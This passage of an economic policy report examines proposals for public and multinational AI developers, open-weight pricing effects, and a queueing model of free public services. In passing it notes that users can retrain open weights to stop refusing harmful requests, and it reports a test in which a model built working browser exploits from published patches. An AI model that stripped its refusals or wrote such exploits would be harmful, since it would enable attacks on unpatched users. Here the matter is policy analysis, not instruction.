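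Grogan argues that no supplier can cut off a government that has a copy of a model's weights. As in Switzerland, this is a better reason to download models than to build them. Grogan also says that open models have reached frontier performance, but the hidden tests contradict this.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it, even if it turns out to be dangerous. When the American government objected to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic shut them down within days. Moonshot couldn't do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse, block accounts and add safeguards after release. Amazon's license requires Ergo's users to follow its acceptable-use policy, but Amazon can't see what they do on their own machines, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful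 requests.

Epoch AI tested how an open-weight model could help attackers. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 used published Firefox fixes to work out how to attack computers that didn't have them yet. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills. Defenders therefore have about half a year between the first closed model with a given skill and an open-weight model with the same skill that anyone can run unsupervised.

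A public developer that wants its open weights to affect prices can't avoid this problem. A model well behind Kimi gives attackers little they don't already have, but it doesn't put pressure on anyone's prices. If the model were good enough to put pressure on Anthropic's prices, releasing it would shorten the time defenders have.

The state could keep the weights private and sell access itself, which would let it monitor use and withdraw a model. But it would lose the competing hosts and would have to pay for inference. The price would then depend on the state's aims again. In the example, a single seller of the open model charges $42.50 if it maximizes profit, and a public firm that sells at cost charges $30.

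## Proposals for an American public option

American campaigners want their government to run an AI model as a public service. Unlike in Switzerland, South Korea and Britain, most of the companies that would lose business are domestic. A country that imports its AI can ignore its suppliers' lost profits, as in the quantity-setting model with foreign firms, but the American government can do so only if it gives more weight to customers than to shareholders.

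### What the advocates would build, own and charge

*How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) proposed a federal agency, the Centers for AI Services, that would develop foundation models and offer them to all American consumers at "a reasonable and reliable cost". The agency might also run simple services such as a chatbot or an image generator, but it would leave specialized products to companies. It could rent what it needs from private suppliers. It would train its models on public-domain works, licensed content and data that citizens had agreed to share.

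Sanders and colleagues wanted an agency about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. Half of that budget would rent about 47,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour. Those chips would provide about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the method used for EUROPA's prize, or six times the ceiling for most of the Claude models released in 2026. The agency could therefore afford a frontier-sized training run, although it would also need to pay for the experiments that come first.

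Serving the model to the whole country is much harder on that budget. If the agency spent the other half on inference and nothing on staff, it would have about $2.40 a year for each American. At Moonshot's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, that buys roughly 650 output tokens a day, or about a page of text, which an agent can use up in seconds. The agency would have to charge users, limit their use or ask Congress for far more money.

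Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, revived the proposal as an alternative to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take half the stock of the leading AI companies. Their public model would be a "competitive baseline that private AI offerings must meet or exceed to win business". Under their proposal, states as well as the federal government could build one. They cite Apertus as the pioneer.

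Ganesh Sitaraman, who co-wrote the comparison of nine governments' public AI efforts, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, published *The National Security Case for Public AI* with the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in 2024. They worry less about consumers than about a government that depends on a handful of companies. A sole supplier can raise its price, or withhold a product because its owner disagrees with a policy. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to build data centers, train and host models on its own cloud, organize public data and hire its own experts. They would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities. For example, a cloud provider might have to serve all customers on equal terms, or stay out of developing models.

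Sitaraman and Pascal argue that public models would create competition even if only government offices could use them, because companies would have to offer the government better terms if it could do the work itself. As with Britain's purchasing program, though, companies could keep charging everyone else what they charge now.

The columnist Ezra Klein set out a broader agenda in The New York Times on May 31, 2026. New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), a blog post that includes Claude's summary of the column, lists proposals for a publicly controlled frontier model, subsidized computing for universities and public agencies, and new public datasets. Klein also wants the government to guarantee a market for AI that solves public problems, as it did for Covid-19 vaccines. The Protein Data Bank is a good precedent for the datasets. It is a publicly funded collection of protein structures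 that AI researchers later used to predict how proteins fold.

| Proposal | Build | Own | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and colleagues | General-purpose models and a few basic services | A federal agency, which may rent computing from companies | A "reasonable and reliable cost" |
| Sitaraman and Pascal | Data centers, cloud services and models for security and other public work | The government, with its own staff | No price given |
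| Klein | A frontier model, datasets and subsidized computing | Public control, with no agency named | No price given |

Klein's proposal for a frontier model is the most demanding of the three. Sitaraman and Pascal's in-house models could be useful to the government even if they were much less capable than frontier models, as long as they did particular jobs well enough.

### Bills and budgets

There appears to be no bill before Congress, and no budget, to build any of these models. The closest legislation concerns the National AI Research Resource, the existing pilot program for researchers. AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) records a Senate bill from April to establish the program in law, with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors. FedScoop reported that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would do the same. Two representatives later introduced a part of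 the draft on audits and transparency for frontier developers, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

A permanent research program would help scientists, but it wouldn't necessarily give the government a model or even its own computers. Sitaraman and Pascal complained that an earlier version of the CREATE AI Act left unclear whether the government or companies would own the equipment. They also pointed to FASST, an Energy Department program for AI in science and security, which seemed likely to rely partly on private infrastructure too. For 2025, the department requested $455 million for FASST, a little over a quarter of what Sanders and colleagues wanted each year.

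Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list from June, includes bills on consumers, developers and employment. These deal with fake images, chatbots for children, chip exports and similar matters, and none of these bills would create a public model. The bill closest to Sitaraman and Pascal's concerns covers how the Defense Department buys cloud services and foundation models. A September bill from Senator Sanders's office would create a cabinet-level AI agency to regulate developers and would pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules in place.

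News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in late September that Congress was unlikely to act on AI before the November elections, except perhaps on electricity costs. Bills that don't pass by early January lapse with the current Congress. The American public option therefore can't yet have affected commercial developers' prices or plans.

### Could the government do it?

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for free markets, replied to Klein in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He thinks government is good at running programs with clear rules, such as sending out Social Security checks, but bad at producing commercial services quickly, so a government model would be "obsolete before it was finished". The tax authority recently needed billions of dollars to update its computers, and Healthcare.gov,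 the federal website for buying health insurance, failed at launch despite years of preparation.

Sanders and colleagues had already answered this objection by noting that federal agencies run space telescopes, particle colliders and nuclear weapons programs. The Webb telescope was years late and billions of dollars over budget, but companies have such failures too, and a government can keep funding a hard project after investors would have given up.

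The telescope is a weak comparison, though, because NASA had no competitors launching better telescopes every few months while it built Webb. An AI model released a year late can be too outdated to compete. Apertus shows that public institutions can train a working model, but its first version was about two years behind.

Both sides use Healthcare.gov as evidence. Sitaraman and Pascal blame its failure on outsourcing, which they say leaves the government without the experts it needs to do the work or judge suppliers. Motif's success in South Korea complicates both arguments. The start-up built a strong model in months within a state program, so publicly funded work doesn't have to be slow, but the people who built the model were not civil servants.

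Nighohossian also expects high costs because chips and AI engineers are scarce, and the government would have to outbid the best-financed companies in history for them. Legislators would fight over where to put the data centers, and might require union labor or American-made equipment. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that a public project would add to private investment rather than displace it. They are probably right about chips, since buying 47,000 of them would be a small purchase compared with the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to computing. Companies would have a bigger problem if a new agency hired away several hundred of their frontier researchers.

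Political control of the model is a harder problem. Somebody has to decide which sources the model treats as reliable and how it weighs competing values, and Nighohossian notes that these choices could change with the president. An administration might prefer The Wall Street Journal to The New York Times, or the reverse. Sanders and colleagues accept that nobody can uproot such a technology every four to eight years. They propose giving power over it to democratic institutions that act in good faith, but do not explain how to achieve this. Sitaraman and Pascal call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

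Openness would help more than either. If the agency published its training data, instructions and weights, outsiders could look for political changes, and anyone could keep running the version from before an election. Users could also leave, since nobody would have to use the public model. But if half the country avoided it, it wouldn't put much pressure on companies. Steptoe's list includes a bill that would let citizens sue when federal employees push an AI provider to limit its model's output. The bill was evidently written with private providers in mind, and a government that runs its own model could limit the output without pushing anyone.

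### How public laboratories already work with companies

Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and used to work on government supercomputing, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that Sitaraman and Pascal based the Vanderbilt paper's picture of government contracting on weapons programs and overlooked the national laboratories. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation pay for large public computing centers, but contractors run many of them. UT-Battelle, for example, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and companies such as IBM and HPE build the machines. Much of the software for training models, including the widely used PyTorch, is open source, and the government can help develop it.

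Lockwood is most scathing about the paper's hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff". AI experts can earn so much at companies that the government would have to pay them more than the president, and money alone wouldn't keep them in a slow bureaucracy. Federal work also stops when Congress fails to pass a budget, and a data center full of idle GPUs loses a great deal of money. Lockwood kept getting paid during one such shutdown only because Lockwood worked for a contractor.

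The critique is partly unfair. Lockwood says the paper calls for the government to build everything from silicon to applications, but the paper's list of public investments starts with data centers and doesn't include making chips. Under its plan, the government would also keep using contractors where necessary. The critique applies even less to Sanders and colleagues, who say explicitly that the agency can assemble what it needs from private suppliers.

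A generous reading of Lockwood's objection suggests that a public model would be better built in a laboratory that the government owns and a contractor runs. Such a laboratory could pay more than the civil service and might keep its staff through a shutdown. Universities built Apertus under a similar arrangement, using a public supercomputer. But an American laboratory run this way would depend on companies for much of its work, so it would provide less of the independence that Sitaraman and Pascal want.

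Lockwood also doubts that government supercomputers are reliable enough to train large models, and challenges a national laboratory to train a trillion-parameter model to completion rather than for just a few steps. The Swiss team finished training a 70-billion-parameter model, though its work slowed when another project took priority on the supercomputer.

Sitaraman and Pascal call the AI industry an oligopoly that will stop innovating without competition, while Lockwood calls it one of the most competitive technology races ever. Two years later, Lockwood looks closer to the truth about models, whose prices have fallen steeply. Sitaraman and Pascal have a better case about chips, where Nvidia still dominates. A public model would add competition among models, where it is needed less than in chips. Lockwood thinks public AI would compete so poorly that there is "zero threat" of it crowding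 out private AI.

### What a baseline has to offer

Sanders and colleagues want the baseline to cover price, quality and ethical development. These aims can conflict, because a developer that uses only licensed or donated data gives up material that its rivals train on. The example of Apertus suggests that performance may suffer as a result. A more ethical public model may therefore put less pressure on commercial developers to improve quality.

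An ethical baseline also puts pressure on companies only if enough customers would switch to get it. Sanders and Schneier say that Apertus far outdoes OpenAI and Anthropic in transparency, sustainability and respect for copyright, and they take this as a sign that public institutions can press companies to behave responsibly. So far, Apertus shows only that a public institution can behave differently. The canton of Ticino chose Apertus partly for its lawful training data, but no company is known to have changed its data practices in response to Apertus.

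The argument about price looks simpler. If the government offers a free or cheap service, it seems companies would have to charge less. That depends on whether the public service can handle everyone who wants to use it.

### How a free service can raise prices

*Luck Out or Outpay?* (Mekonnen, 2026) models a private seller with no production costs that competes with a free public service of limited capacity. When too many people want the free service, a lottery determines who gets it. Buyers must choose between entering the lottery and buying from the private seller. Mekonnen, an economist at Brown University, had housing, education and health care in mind.

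In Mekonnen's example, a quarter of buyers value the good at $1, half value it at $4, and a quarter value it at $11. Without a public service, the seller can charge $1 and earn $1 per buyer in the market, charge $4 and earn $3, or charge $11 and earn $2.75, so it charges $4. The buyers who value the good at $1 go without, the middle group pays what the good is worth to them, and the top group gains $7 each. Averaged over all buyers, consumer surplus is $1.75.

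The government now opens a free service with room for a quarter of buyers, intended for those who went without. If nobody else changed their behavior, consumer surplus would rise to $2. But the middle group gains nothing by paying $4, so those buyers want the free service too. The seller has two ways to respond.

- It can cut its price to $2, which keeps half of the middle group. It then earns $1 per buyer in the market.
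- It can give up the middle group. Three-quarters of buyers then compete for places that cover one-quarter, so each has a one-in-three chance. A buyer who values the good at $11 will pay up to two-thirds of that, or 22/3 ($7.33), to be sure of getting it. The seller earns $1.83.

It gives up the middle group, and the price nearly doubles.

| Value of the good to the buyer | Share of buyers | Gain per buyer before | Gain per buyer after |
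|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| $4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| $11 | 1/4 | 7.00 | 3.67 |
| Average | | 1.75 | 1.67 |

Average consumer surplus falls from $1.75 to about $1.67 per buyer. But three-quarters of buyers are better off, and a government that cares most about people who couldn't afford the good might be satisfied. Total surplus, which includes the seller's profit, falls further, from $4.75 to $3.50 per buyer, because half of all buyers now end up with nothing, compared with a quarter before.

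A short formula shows why the seller gains from crowding the public service. Let v be the value of the good to the seller's least keen customer, k the number of free places, and d the number of people who want one. The highest price that this customer will pay is

P = v(1 − k/d)

where k/d is the chance of getting a free place. Each customer the seller turns away joins the lottery, which raises d and makes the free service worse. The remaining customers will then pay more to avoid it. The seller still earns less than it did before the service opened ($1.83 instead of $3), so crowding only limits its losses. For any smooth and reasonably regular spread of valuations, Mekonnen proves that a single seller always leaves the public service with more applicants than places, however large the service is.

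### When more capacity lowers the price

The same steps give the outcome for services of other sizes.

| Free places, as a share of buyers | Price | Chance of a free place | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | – | 1.75 |
| 2% | 3.68 | 8% | 2.01 |
| 10% | 9.53 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 7.33 | 33% | 1.67 |
| 50% | 3.67 | 67% | 3.33 |

A tiny service lowers the price slightly, because the seller prefers a small price cut to losing half its potential customers. Once capacity reaches 3 percent of buyers, the seller gives up the middle group and raises its price sharply. From there, each additional place makes the lottery more attractive and brings the price down. Consumers overall are better off than without the service once it covers a little over 26 percent of buyers, and the price drops below $4 at about 48 percent. In this example, a pilot program for a tenth of the population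 would make the service look harmful, even though a program five times as large would benefit consumers greatly.

The jump happens because the top group values the good so much more than everyone else does. With a smooth spread of valuations, the price changes gradually. As capacity grows, the chance of a free place always rises, which pushes the price down. But the seller also serves fewer people, and its least keen customer is now someone who values the good more, which pushes the price up. Mekonnen shows that every increase in capacity lowers the price, or at least doesn't raise it, if and only if

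vf(v)/(1 − F(v)) + w(v) × vφ′(v)/φ(v) ≥ 2

for every value v at which the seller might draw the line between its customers and the lottery. F(v) is the share of buyers who value the good at less than v, and f(v) is how densely buyers cluster around v. φ(v) is the extra revenue an ordinary monopolist would get by also serving buyers who value the good at v, and φ′(v) is how fast that revenue rises with v. The weight w(v) is the chance of a free place when the line is at v. The first term measures how quickly the seller loses customers as it moves the line up. The second measures how quickly the cost of turning customers away rises. If the two are large enough, the seller can't profitably retreat to a few eager customers.

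This condition holds if buyers' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100. A single seller then charges $50 if there is no public service and $37.50 if one covers a quarter of buyers. The condition fails if only 5 percent of buyers value the good at less than $50 and the rest are spread between $50 and $100. A single seller then already serves 95 percent of buyers, so a small free service mostly replaces guaranteed access with a lottery. Total surplus keeps falling until the service covers about 24 percent of buyers. A public option therefore does the most good where private prices shut many people out. Commercial developers already offer free versions of their chatbots, which leaves fewer excluded people for a public chatbot to help.

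### More than one private seller

Competition among sellers weakens their incentive to crowd the public service. A seller that turns customers away loses all the revenue from them, but it shares the benefit of the longer public queue with the others, so its own part is small when there are many sellers.

Suppose three identical sellers serve the buyers in the first example, with free places for a quarter of buyers, and choose their quantities at the same time. If they sell only to the top group at $7.33, each earns $0.61 per buyer in the market. Any one of them could earn $0.68 by also selling to some of the middle group, even though this would cut the price to about $1.81. The sellers therefore end up charging about $1.39, compared with the $4 they would charge without the free service. Two sellers could keep the price at $7.33, because neither would gain by selling to the middle group too.

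When valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the price with N sellers is

P = 100(1 − k)/(N + 1)

where k is now the share of buyers that the free service can cover. With eight sellers, the OECD's count of developers at the frontier of price and performance, a service for a quarter of buyers lowers the price from $11.10 to $8.30, and three-quarters of those who rely on it get a place. As the number of sellers grows without limit, the price falls to production cost and the queue disappears.

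Routine AI work is close to this competitive case. The risk of deliberate crowding is greater for long agentic tasks, where closed developers face much less competition. But people will queue for a public model only if it is good at such tasks, and no public model is good at them yet.

### Which assumptions fit AI

Computing power limits free inference, so a popular public chatbot would need daily limits or waiting lists, or would respond slowly at busy times. Sanders and colleagues expected this and said the public should help decide how to share out access. Unlike Mekonnen's seller, a commercial developer saves computing power when it gives up customers, so it has more reason to keep only the most eager ones.

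The assumption that buyers must choose between public and private fits AI less well. A company that builds one model into its product may have to choose, but a person can try the public chatbot first and pay for Claude when the public one is full. In Mekonnen's analysis of this case, the private seller can no longer lengthen the queue, because everyone is already in it. In the example, the seller still charges $4, and average consumer surplus rises from $1.75 to $2.56. Buyers who value the good at $1 do worse than under the forced choice, since their chance of a free place falls from a third to a quarter. An agency could protect them by making people choose, for instance by asking them to enroll for a year, but the seller would then have a reason to crowd the public service.

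A paid service with enough capacity for everyone comes closer to the baseline that Sanders and Schneier describe. In an appendix, Mekonnen considers a public service that charges a price and offers lower quality. Suppose valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100, one private seller charges $50, and a public model that is half as useful costs $20 and can serve everyone. The seller's most profitable response is to cut its price to $40. Anyone who would pay $20 for the public model then prefers the private one, so the public service has no users, but the seller's existing customers each pay $10 less. If the public model cost $25 or more, the seller could keep charging $50.

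Such a service would be hard to defend in a budget hearing. It needs a model that people would switch to and chips available at short notice, yet if it succeeded in holding down commercial prices, few people would use it. If Congress then closed it for lack of users, the price would go back to $50.

Downloadable weights avoid the queue, because one person's download doesn't leave less for anyone else. As long as competing hosts can rent more chips at the same price, a closed developer gains nothing by turning customers away. But when chips are scarce, customers who move to the open model raise the hosts' costs, so a closed developer can again make the alternative worse by sending people to it. This would do less harm than a lottery, because the hosts' higher prices would direct the scarce computing to the people who value it most.

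## Proposals for a multinational public developer

The United States could pay for a frontier model alone if Congress wanted one, but Canada, Spain or Sweden would struggle to. Two groups of researchers have proposed that middle-sized countries build one together. Neither group includes the United States in its plan, though others have suggested an American-led alliance.

The economic argument for a multinational developer is that countries that train a model together pay the fixed cost of training only once. They would save little by sharing inference, because its cost grows with use. If ten countries each train their own model, they pay for training ten times, and each spends too little to get near the frontier. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) consider $30 million for a public model, or $500 million for a public data center, too little to compete with the leading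 developers. They also warn that a country that backs a private company may lose it to a foreign buyer. For example, the American chipmaker AMD bought Finland's Silo AI, which had used public supercomputers.

### How much computing these countries have

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures. The memo was published by an Oxford research center, and its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It puts the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and China had 231,000. The six G7 members other than the United States had 79,000 combined, about a fourteenth of the American total.

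The memo also projects what the leading developers will spend, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These figures are extrapolated from the estimated costs of xAI's Grok 4 and of the cluster behind Grok 3, assuming that training costs grow 2.4 times a year and cluster costs 1.9 times. The training figure for 2026 looks too high for most frontier models. By the method used for EUROPA's prize, reaching the 10²⁶ FLOP ceiling for most of this year's Claude models would take about 69 million GPU hours and cost $139 million at $2 an hour, an eighth of the projection.

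Europe's existing JUPITER supercomputer would need about four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP using all 24,000 of its chips, and scientists would lose access to it for that time. The memo's proposal also relies on five planned European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027. A few determined governments could therefore carry out a single training run. Pooling resources is more useful for covering the failed experiments before the run, the salaries, and the next model a few months later.

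Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about staffing because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes a French researcher who has spent ten years at Google in California, so it is weak evidence of how many researchers would move back.

### Two designs

Tan and colleagues want to merge existing national efforts into a Public AI Company. Each country would contribute a "national entity", either a private developer such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. The shared company would handle pretraining, computing, branding and product strategy, and would offer software developers "one API, not twenty". The national entities would adapt the model to local languages and run it in local data centers. Abecassis and colleagues focus on what the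 partnership should be able to do and leave most of its structure to the founding governments.

| | Public AI Company | Oxford blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A consortium of national companies and laboratories, as a merger, a cooperative or a looser federation | The members decide |
| Funding | State equity, promises to buy, and privileged access to public data and computers | Members contribute money, computing, data or staff, perhaps in proportion to their means, as at the physics laboratory CERN |
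| Product | Frontier models and a service to run them | A general frontier model, with an emphasis on reliability |
| Intended customers | Consumers, companies and governments, through the national entities | Members' governments and industries, especially those that need reliable AI |

The Public AI Company would start with a small pilot. Tan and colleagues think ten people could build a first product in three months from existing open models, using 100,000 GPU hours at a cost of about $150,000. Britain gave Cosine five times as much computing time. The pilot would test whether anyone wants the service and whether the laboratories can work together, but it couldn't show that they can train a frontier model.

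Finding customers may be harder than the plan suggests. ChatGPT had about 80 percent of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's Le Chat had less than 4 percent in France, its home country. The Oxford blueprint's intended customers are more promising, since a bank or health ministry might pay extra for a model that makes fewer mistakes. But they would do so only if the public model were more reliable, and reliability is a weakness of Apertus.

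Neither plan settles how the developer would recover its training costs. The Oxford memo assumes, for illustration, that the partnership would license its models. If the partnership published the weights instead, it would earn little from them, and its members would have to fund each new model. Tan and colleagues suggest that each national entity could operate as a regulated utility, earning a fixed return on its computers and data. Because models go out of date quickly, a regulator might let the entity recover its investment within two or three years. Customers would then pay more in those years, leaving the entity less room to undercut private developers.

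### What exists so far

Nobody has founded either organization. The closest thing to a pilot of the Public AI Company is the Public AI Inference Utility, which opened on September 2, 2025, to give people outside Switzerland access to Apertus, according to Public AI's *International Access to Swiss AI's Apertus Language Model Now Available* (2025). It takes the first step that Tan and colleagues recommended, building demand for an existing public model. It also provides the mass-market service that the Swiss universities did not offer when they released the model.

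The Utility's partners, according to Public AI, include public computing centers in Switzerland and Australia, AI Singapore, and commercial hosts such as Amazon's cloud business. The Utility has also asked volunteers to help write its software. A service that depends on donated computing and volunteers can show people what a public model is like, but it isn't built to take millions of customers from ChatGPT. Amazon sells AI and owns part of Anthropic, so it would be unlikely to support a public service that could compete on that scale.

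Current AI has much more money. France and a group of foundations and companies launched this nonprofit at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) described the investment as $400 million. The best-known figure, $2.5 billion over five years, is a fundraising target. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* says that Current AI "is mobilizing" this sum, which readers could easily take to mean it already has the money. *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, from the MacArthur Foundation, one of the funders, says the partnership aims to raise it.

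Commitments stood at just over $400 million in July 2026, including €100 million from France, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. They had therefore barely grown in 17 months, and Current AI would need nearly $600 million a year to reach its target on time. In June, it made its first grants, totaling $3.2 million, or less than one percent of the commitments, to four organizations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The grants fund work such as datasets covering more than 50 African languages.

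Even the full $2.5 billion would be only $500 million a year, about the Oxford memo's estimate for one leading training run in 2025. South Korea alone plans to spend more than $2.5 billion on its frontier project. But Current AI is seeking a complete set of open components, from chips to applications, rather than trying to train a frontier model. It has worked with the Indian government on an offline device that runs AI in 22 languages.

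Its chatbot, Alpha Chat, came out in Geneva in July. Ten organizations, including Hugging Face and Mozilla, built it in seven weeks around Switzerland's Apertus model. EPFL calls it experimental. Users can delete all their data with one click, see which tools the chatbot is using, and check how much time and energy they have used. The chatbot also avoids presenting itself as a person. Commercial developers could copy any of these features cheaply if customers started to demand them, so a public developer might be able to discipline the market without a frontier model. No developer is yet known to have copied them because of Alpha Chat.

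Google is one of Current AI's funders, and The Next Web also lists Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as a funder. The funders don't expect a financial return, and their support doesn't prove that they influence the work. But Google is a frontier developer, and it would have less reason to fund a public alternative if Alpha Chat began to win customers from Gemini.

### What public support did for Airbus

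Both plans use Airbus as a precedent. In the late 1960s, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas dominated the market for large passenger jets, and European manufacturers were too small and divided to compete. France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, formed a consortium, financed its aircraft and promised it sales. Britain made the wings, Germany the fuselages and Spain the tail sections, while France worked on avionics and assembled the planes.

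Airbus took a long time to pay off. In 1995, a quarter of a century after the project began, the economists Damien Neven and Paul Seabright had to use a simulation to judge whether the public investment would be profitable, and estimated that it would earn a comfortable return. Ten years later, Seabright's *National and European Champions* still described Airbus's commercial success as recent.

Most of the gain came from profits Boeing would otherwise have earned. Airlines and their passengers gained only modestly. Competition pushed prices down, but each manufacturer made fewer planes at a higher cost per plane, and Airbus also weakened McDonnell Douglas. McDonnell Douglas might not have survived even without Airbus, but Seabright doubts that American authorities would have let Boeing buy it without Airbus to compete with the merged company.

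Airbus therefore resembles the public firm in the quantity-setting example that faced foreign rivals and helped its own country largely at the expense of foreign shareholders. Seabright concludes that such subsidies can make sense for Europe and still be self-defeating for the world, because other governments can respond with their own subsidies.

American Compass (2023), a think tank that favors industrial policy, gives a more favorable account, in which Airbus kept European workers employed, built up a whole industry and overtook Boeing. But it also blames Boeing for cutting research, outsourcing aggressively and handing cash to shareholders. If those choices badly damaged Boeing, public support deserves only part of the credit for Airbus's success. A public AI developer can't count on OpenAI and Anthropic making the same mistakes.

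R Street, a free-market think tank, concedes that Airbus built competitive planes but thinks political ownership did lasting harm. Its main evidence is the A380, a giant airliner that ran more than two years late and cost the parent company an initial $7 billion. Airbus's chief executive called political interference "a poison", and when the company had to cut jobs, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose them.

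R Street's article argues against the American government taking shares in AI companies, claiming that state ownership consistently leads to stagnation. Airbus doesn't fit that claim, since the same governments owned it while it was catching up with Boeing. The A380 better supports the narrower claim that governments which agree to build a product may fight over the jobs once it runs into trouble. R Street also argues that political owners suppress the fast iteration and tolerance for risk that frontier AI rewards. That objection is harder to answer with Airbus, because aircraft manufacturers don't need to move nearly as fast.

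### How AI differs from aircraft

Seabright gives three reasons why aerospace suited public sponsorship: fixed costs were high, the cost of each plane fell as output grew, and the products were fairly similar, since customers wanted to carry a given number of people a given distance, safely and with as little fuel as possible. An entrant mainly needed commitment, so a government willing to keep paying was an advantage. Seabright lists most software among the industries where flexibility matters more and this approach would probably fail.

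AI has the high fixed costs of aerospace and much of the unpredictability of software. But Erdil's analysis implies that a bigger developer has no cost advantage in inference once it has enough requests to fill its batches.

The biggest difference between airliners and AI models is how quickly they become outdated. Tan and colleagues report that Boeing's 747 program cost $10 billion to $20 billion in today's money, and the Oxford memo projects that a single leading AI cluster will cost about the same in 2028. But a manufacturer can sell an airliner for decades, while the cluster's models may be outdated within a year. A public AI developer that took 25 years to become profitable would have to pay for dozens of generations of models first.

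Copying an AI model also costs almost nothing. A new developer can download a strong model and build on it, whereas a new aircraft maker in 1965 couldn't copy a Boeing 707. This makes entry cheaper for the public developer and for everyone else. A European ministry can already run Kimi K3.1 Pro or Mistral Large 4, while an airline that disliked Boeing's prices in 1970 had few other suppliers.

Governments could also arrange demand more easily for aircraft than for AI, because they owned or influenced many of the airlines, whereas AI has hundreds of millions of users. Tan and colleagues accept that industrial policy for AI will therefore have to work mainly through supply, which weakens their suggestion that governments make purchase commitments.

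### When one pooled developer does better

The earlier example with flat costs can illustrate the effect of pooling. Two closed developers produce at $20 a unit and charge $46.7. Suppose all their customers live in four equal-sized countries that own neither company. A public developer that spends $50 on training has a handicap of 40, and each doubling of its budget reduces the handicap by 10. It publishes its weights, so hosts sell the model at cost.

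| | Total spent on training | Handicap | Price | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four national models | 200 | 40 | 46.7 | 0 |
| One pooled model | 200 | 20 | 40 | 378 |
| One pooled model, with half the money wasted | 200 | 30 | 46.7 | 0 |

The national models don't affect the price, however many there are, because hosts would have to charge $60 for any of them. The pooled model costs the same in total as the national models, but each country contributes $50 and its customers save about $94. No country would fund the pooled model alone, because it would spend $200 to save its customers about $94.

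The agreement is fragile, though. If one country leaves, the remaining $150 buys a handicap of about 24, and each country's customers gain only $34. The other three countries are still paying $50 each, so they would want to leave too. Customers also gain less than the project costs if more than about a fifth of the budget goes on duplicated work or badly placed data centers.

Pooling works in this example because everyone knows that more money will produce a better model. If nobody knows which method will work, separate attempts may be better. If four laboratories each try a different new method with a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59 percent, compared with 20 percent if they all join a single attempt. The same reasoning supports South Korea's contest and SPRIND's program. Abecassis and colleagues propose combining many small experiments with a few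 large training runs, which would keep much of the advantage of separate attempts if the partnership didn't commit to one method too early.

Countries can share the expensive pretraining and still adapt the model to Estonian or Catalan themselves, as both plans would allow, so language gives them less reason to have separate developers. Separate pretraining makes more sense for a country that wants unusual rules on data, such as Switzerland's.

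### When members want different things

Members that own AI companies will have different interests in the project from members that only buy AI. In the example, the pooled model reduces each closed developer's profit by $311. If one of the four countries owned one of those developers, it would lose $311 in profit to save its customers $94, and the four countries together would lose money on the project. France would face a milder conflict because Mistral has a much smaller share of the market. Making Mistral part of the Public AI Company would ease the conflict but leave customers with one fewer independent European supplier.

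Governments will also want a share of the work. Tan and colleagues recommend starting with four laboratories and no permanent national quotas, so that the company can give each job to whoever does it best. That would limit waste, but it removes one of the main reasons for a government to join. Airbus, by contrast, divided the work on wings, tails and fuselages among its member countries. A country whose laboratory lost the pretraining work might well stop paying, and in the example one departure is enough to end the project.

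Closing projects or laboratories would be even harder. Seabright finds no good evidence that politicians are worse than private companies at choosing projects, but they are much worse at ending them. Closures matter because replacing unproductive plants with productive ones accounted for half the growth in labor productivity in British manufacturing between 1980 and 1992. A multinational developer could close its weakest laboratory only if a member government accepted the loss of its national entity.

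Tan and colleagues propose clear milestones and a planned shutdown if the company doesn't deliver. That would protect taxpayers, but it could also make the company less credible. Seabright thinks it may have helped Airbus that it was hard to close, because this made its entry into the market credible. A hospital choosing an AI supplier would worry about a developer that might close in two years. Published weights would reduce that worry, though the hospital would have to find someone else to update the model.

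## A public project that puts safety before speed

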